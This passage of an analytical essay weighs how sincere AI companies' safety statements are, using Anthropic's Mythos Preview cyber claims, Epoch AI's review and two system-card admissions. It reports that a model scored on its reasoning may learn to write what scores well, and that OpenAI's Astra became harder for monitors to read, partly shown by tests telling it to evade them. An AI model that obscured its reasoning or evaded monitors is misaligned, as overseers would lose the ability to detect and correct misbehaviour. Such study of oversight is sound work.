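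**Does it lead to outside access, spending or delay?** This test is the hardest to pass insincerely because the company has to give something up. Even so, a company can call a delay a precaution when it was short of computers anyway, or count ordinary engineering as safety work. It can let outsiders in but choose what they may ask, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Withholding a model also prevents critics from examining it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who summarises Anthropic's message as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself."

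An observer can check whether a statement says the company acted or the model did. "The model broke out" and "we ran the model without its usual safeguards" can describe the same event, but only the second shows whose decision to examine. A company that names itself can draw criticism. Anthropic disclosed that its own technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the program that scored it in training. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well instead of what it is doing. Redwood Research responded with a post whose title said that the error and earlier ones like it demonstrated "inadequate processes". But naming who acted is not enough, because an executive can "take full responsibility" without identifying any decision that someone got wrong.

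An insincere company with good advisers could pass most of these tests. To pass all of them, though, it would have to publish claims that others could refute, give access to people able to refute them, and spend money on the problem, which is much of what the public wants from a sincere company.

### What an outside check can settle

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which begins by separating the two skills in that claim. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means working out how to use that weakness, for example to run the attacker's own code.

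Epoch AI combined about 15 exploitation tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics had read their evidence correctly, but it could not have shown the difference between the models.

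Anthropic's claim about finding flaws was harder to assess. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This rise could reflect the ability Anthropic claimed, but it could also come from more searching. Anthropic's programme for securing software offered partners up to $100 million of free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

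The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, ran a tougher test of Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

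Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Mythos Preview and found an improvement on earlier models, in a field that was already improving quickly. But Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The outside checks supported one half of Anthropic's claim, left the other half uncertain and showed that some of its critics were mistaken. The checks were not fully independent, since Epoch AI took some of its scores from Anthropic. They also could not show why Anthropic made the claim. Even if Epoch AI had found no leap, Anthropic might still have believed there was one, as OpenAI believed in the dangers of GPT-2. But the results make it hard to argue that Anthropic's warning had no basis.

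### Two admissions from system cards

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it remained "deeply uncertain about whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally." Five months later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol," meaning that its monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning.

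Anthropic's admission does better on the seven questions than a critic might expect. It is clear what the admission is about, and there is little reason to think Anthropic is hiding the answer. The model was not going on general sale. Anthropic wrote nearly 40 pages on the matter and brought in an outside research organisation and a clinical psychiatrist. The company is also the grammatical subject of the sentence. But no agreed test could show that the admission is false, and no customer or regulator would have to do anything differently because of it. It would also have been just as true of the previous Claude, so readers learn nothing new about this one. Some will still come away thinking that the product might be a kind of person.

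OpenAI's admission compares one named model with another, so someone with access to both models and their reasoning could check whether it is true. The admission is also unwelcome for OpenAI, whose safeguards include reading that reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence came mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Six days after the launch, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

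OpenAI does less well on the remaining questions. The card came out on the same day as OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." The two statements are compatible, because a model can misbehave less often and be harder to catch when it does, but a customer would need to know both. OpenAI says it also uses a significant amount of computing power to monitor Astra wherever the model uses other software, but this monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that has become less informative. The wording "monitorability has decreased" also leaves out who caused the change, although OpenAI chose how to train the model.

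The Supreme Court's advice about confessions applies here too, because OpenAI listed its admission alongside several claims of improvement. An outside review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, mostly accepts the statement about monitoring but finds some of OpenAI's reassurances unjustified, including the idea that better behaviour in tests is good news about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model. The critic said Anthropic could truthfully claim only that the model had set new high scores on Anthropic's own tests.

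It would be unfair to judge the companies by this contrast between two sentences. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI research, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model." Later events could confirm such a specific admission, and seven months afterwards Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. In another card that September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It released the models anyway, so the admission had little consequence for the company, but readers can see what changed and why.

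### Sincere, true and self-serving

A dentist who tells a patient that a tooth needs filling may believe it, be right about it and make money from it. Similarly, Anthropic could sincerely think Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, be largely right about what the model could do, and gain customers who wanted to buy from the company with the most powerful model. Showing that it gained customers would not count against its sincerity or accuracy, though arguments about AI companies often assume that a statement which helps the speaker must be false or dishonest.

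Motives are also hard to identify because people in the same company can have different ones. A researcher may want a sentence in a system card because it is true, a lawyer because it may prevent a lawsuit, and a marketing manager because it sounds impressive. People can even send a signal without meaning to, and Spence points out that someone who gets an education need not think of it as a signal. Internal documents sometimes establish a motive, as Brown & Williamson's memo about doubt helped to do for the tobacco industry, but they may take decades to emerge.

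The effect of a statement is easier to study than the intent behind it. Researchers can tally how newspapers reported the statement, or test what readers conclude from it. The day after Astra's release, The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks and admits it is better at hiding." The headline attributes OpenAI's admission to the model and implies that the model is skilled at concealment. Whatever OpenAI intended, this could mislead readers about who was speaking. OpenAI could correct the headline in one sentence, and should want to do so whether or not anyone there liked it.
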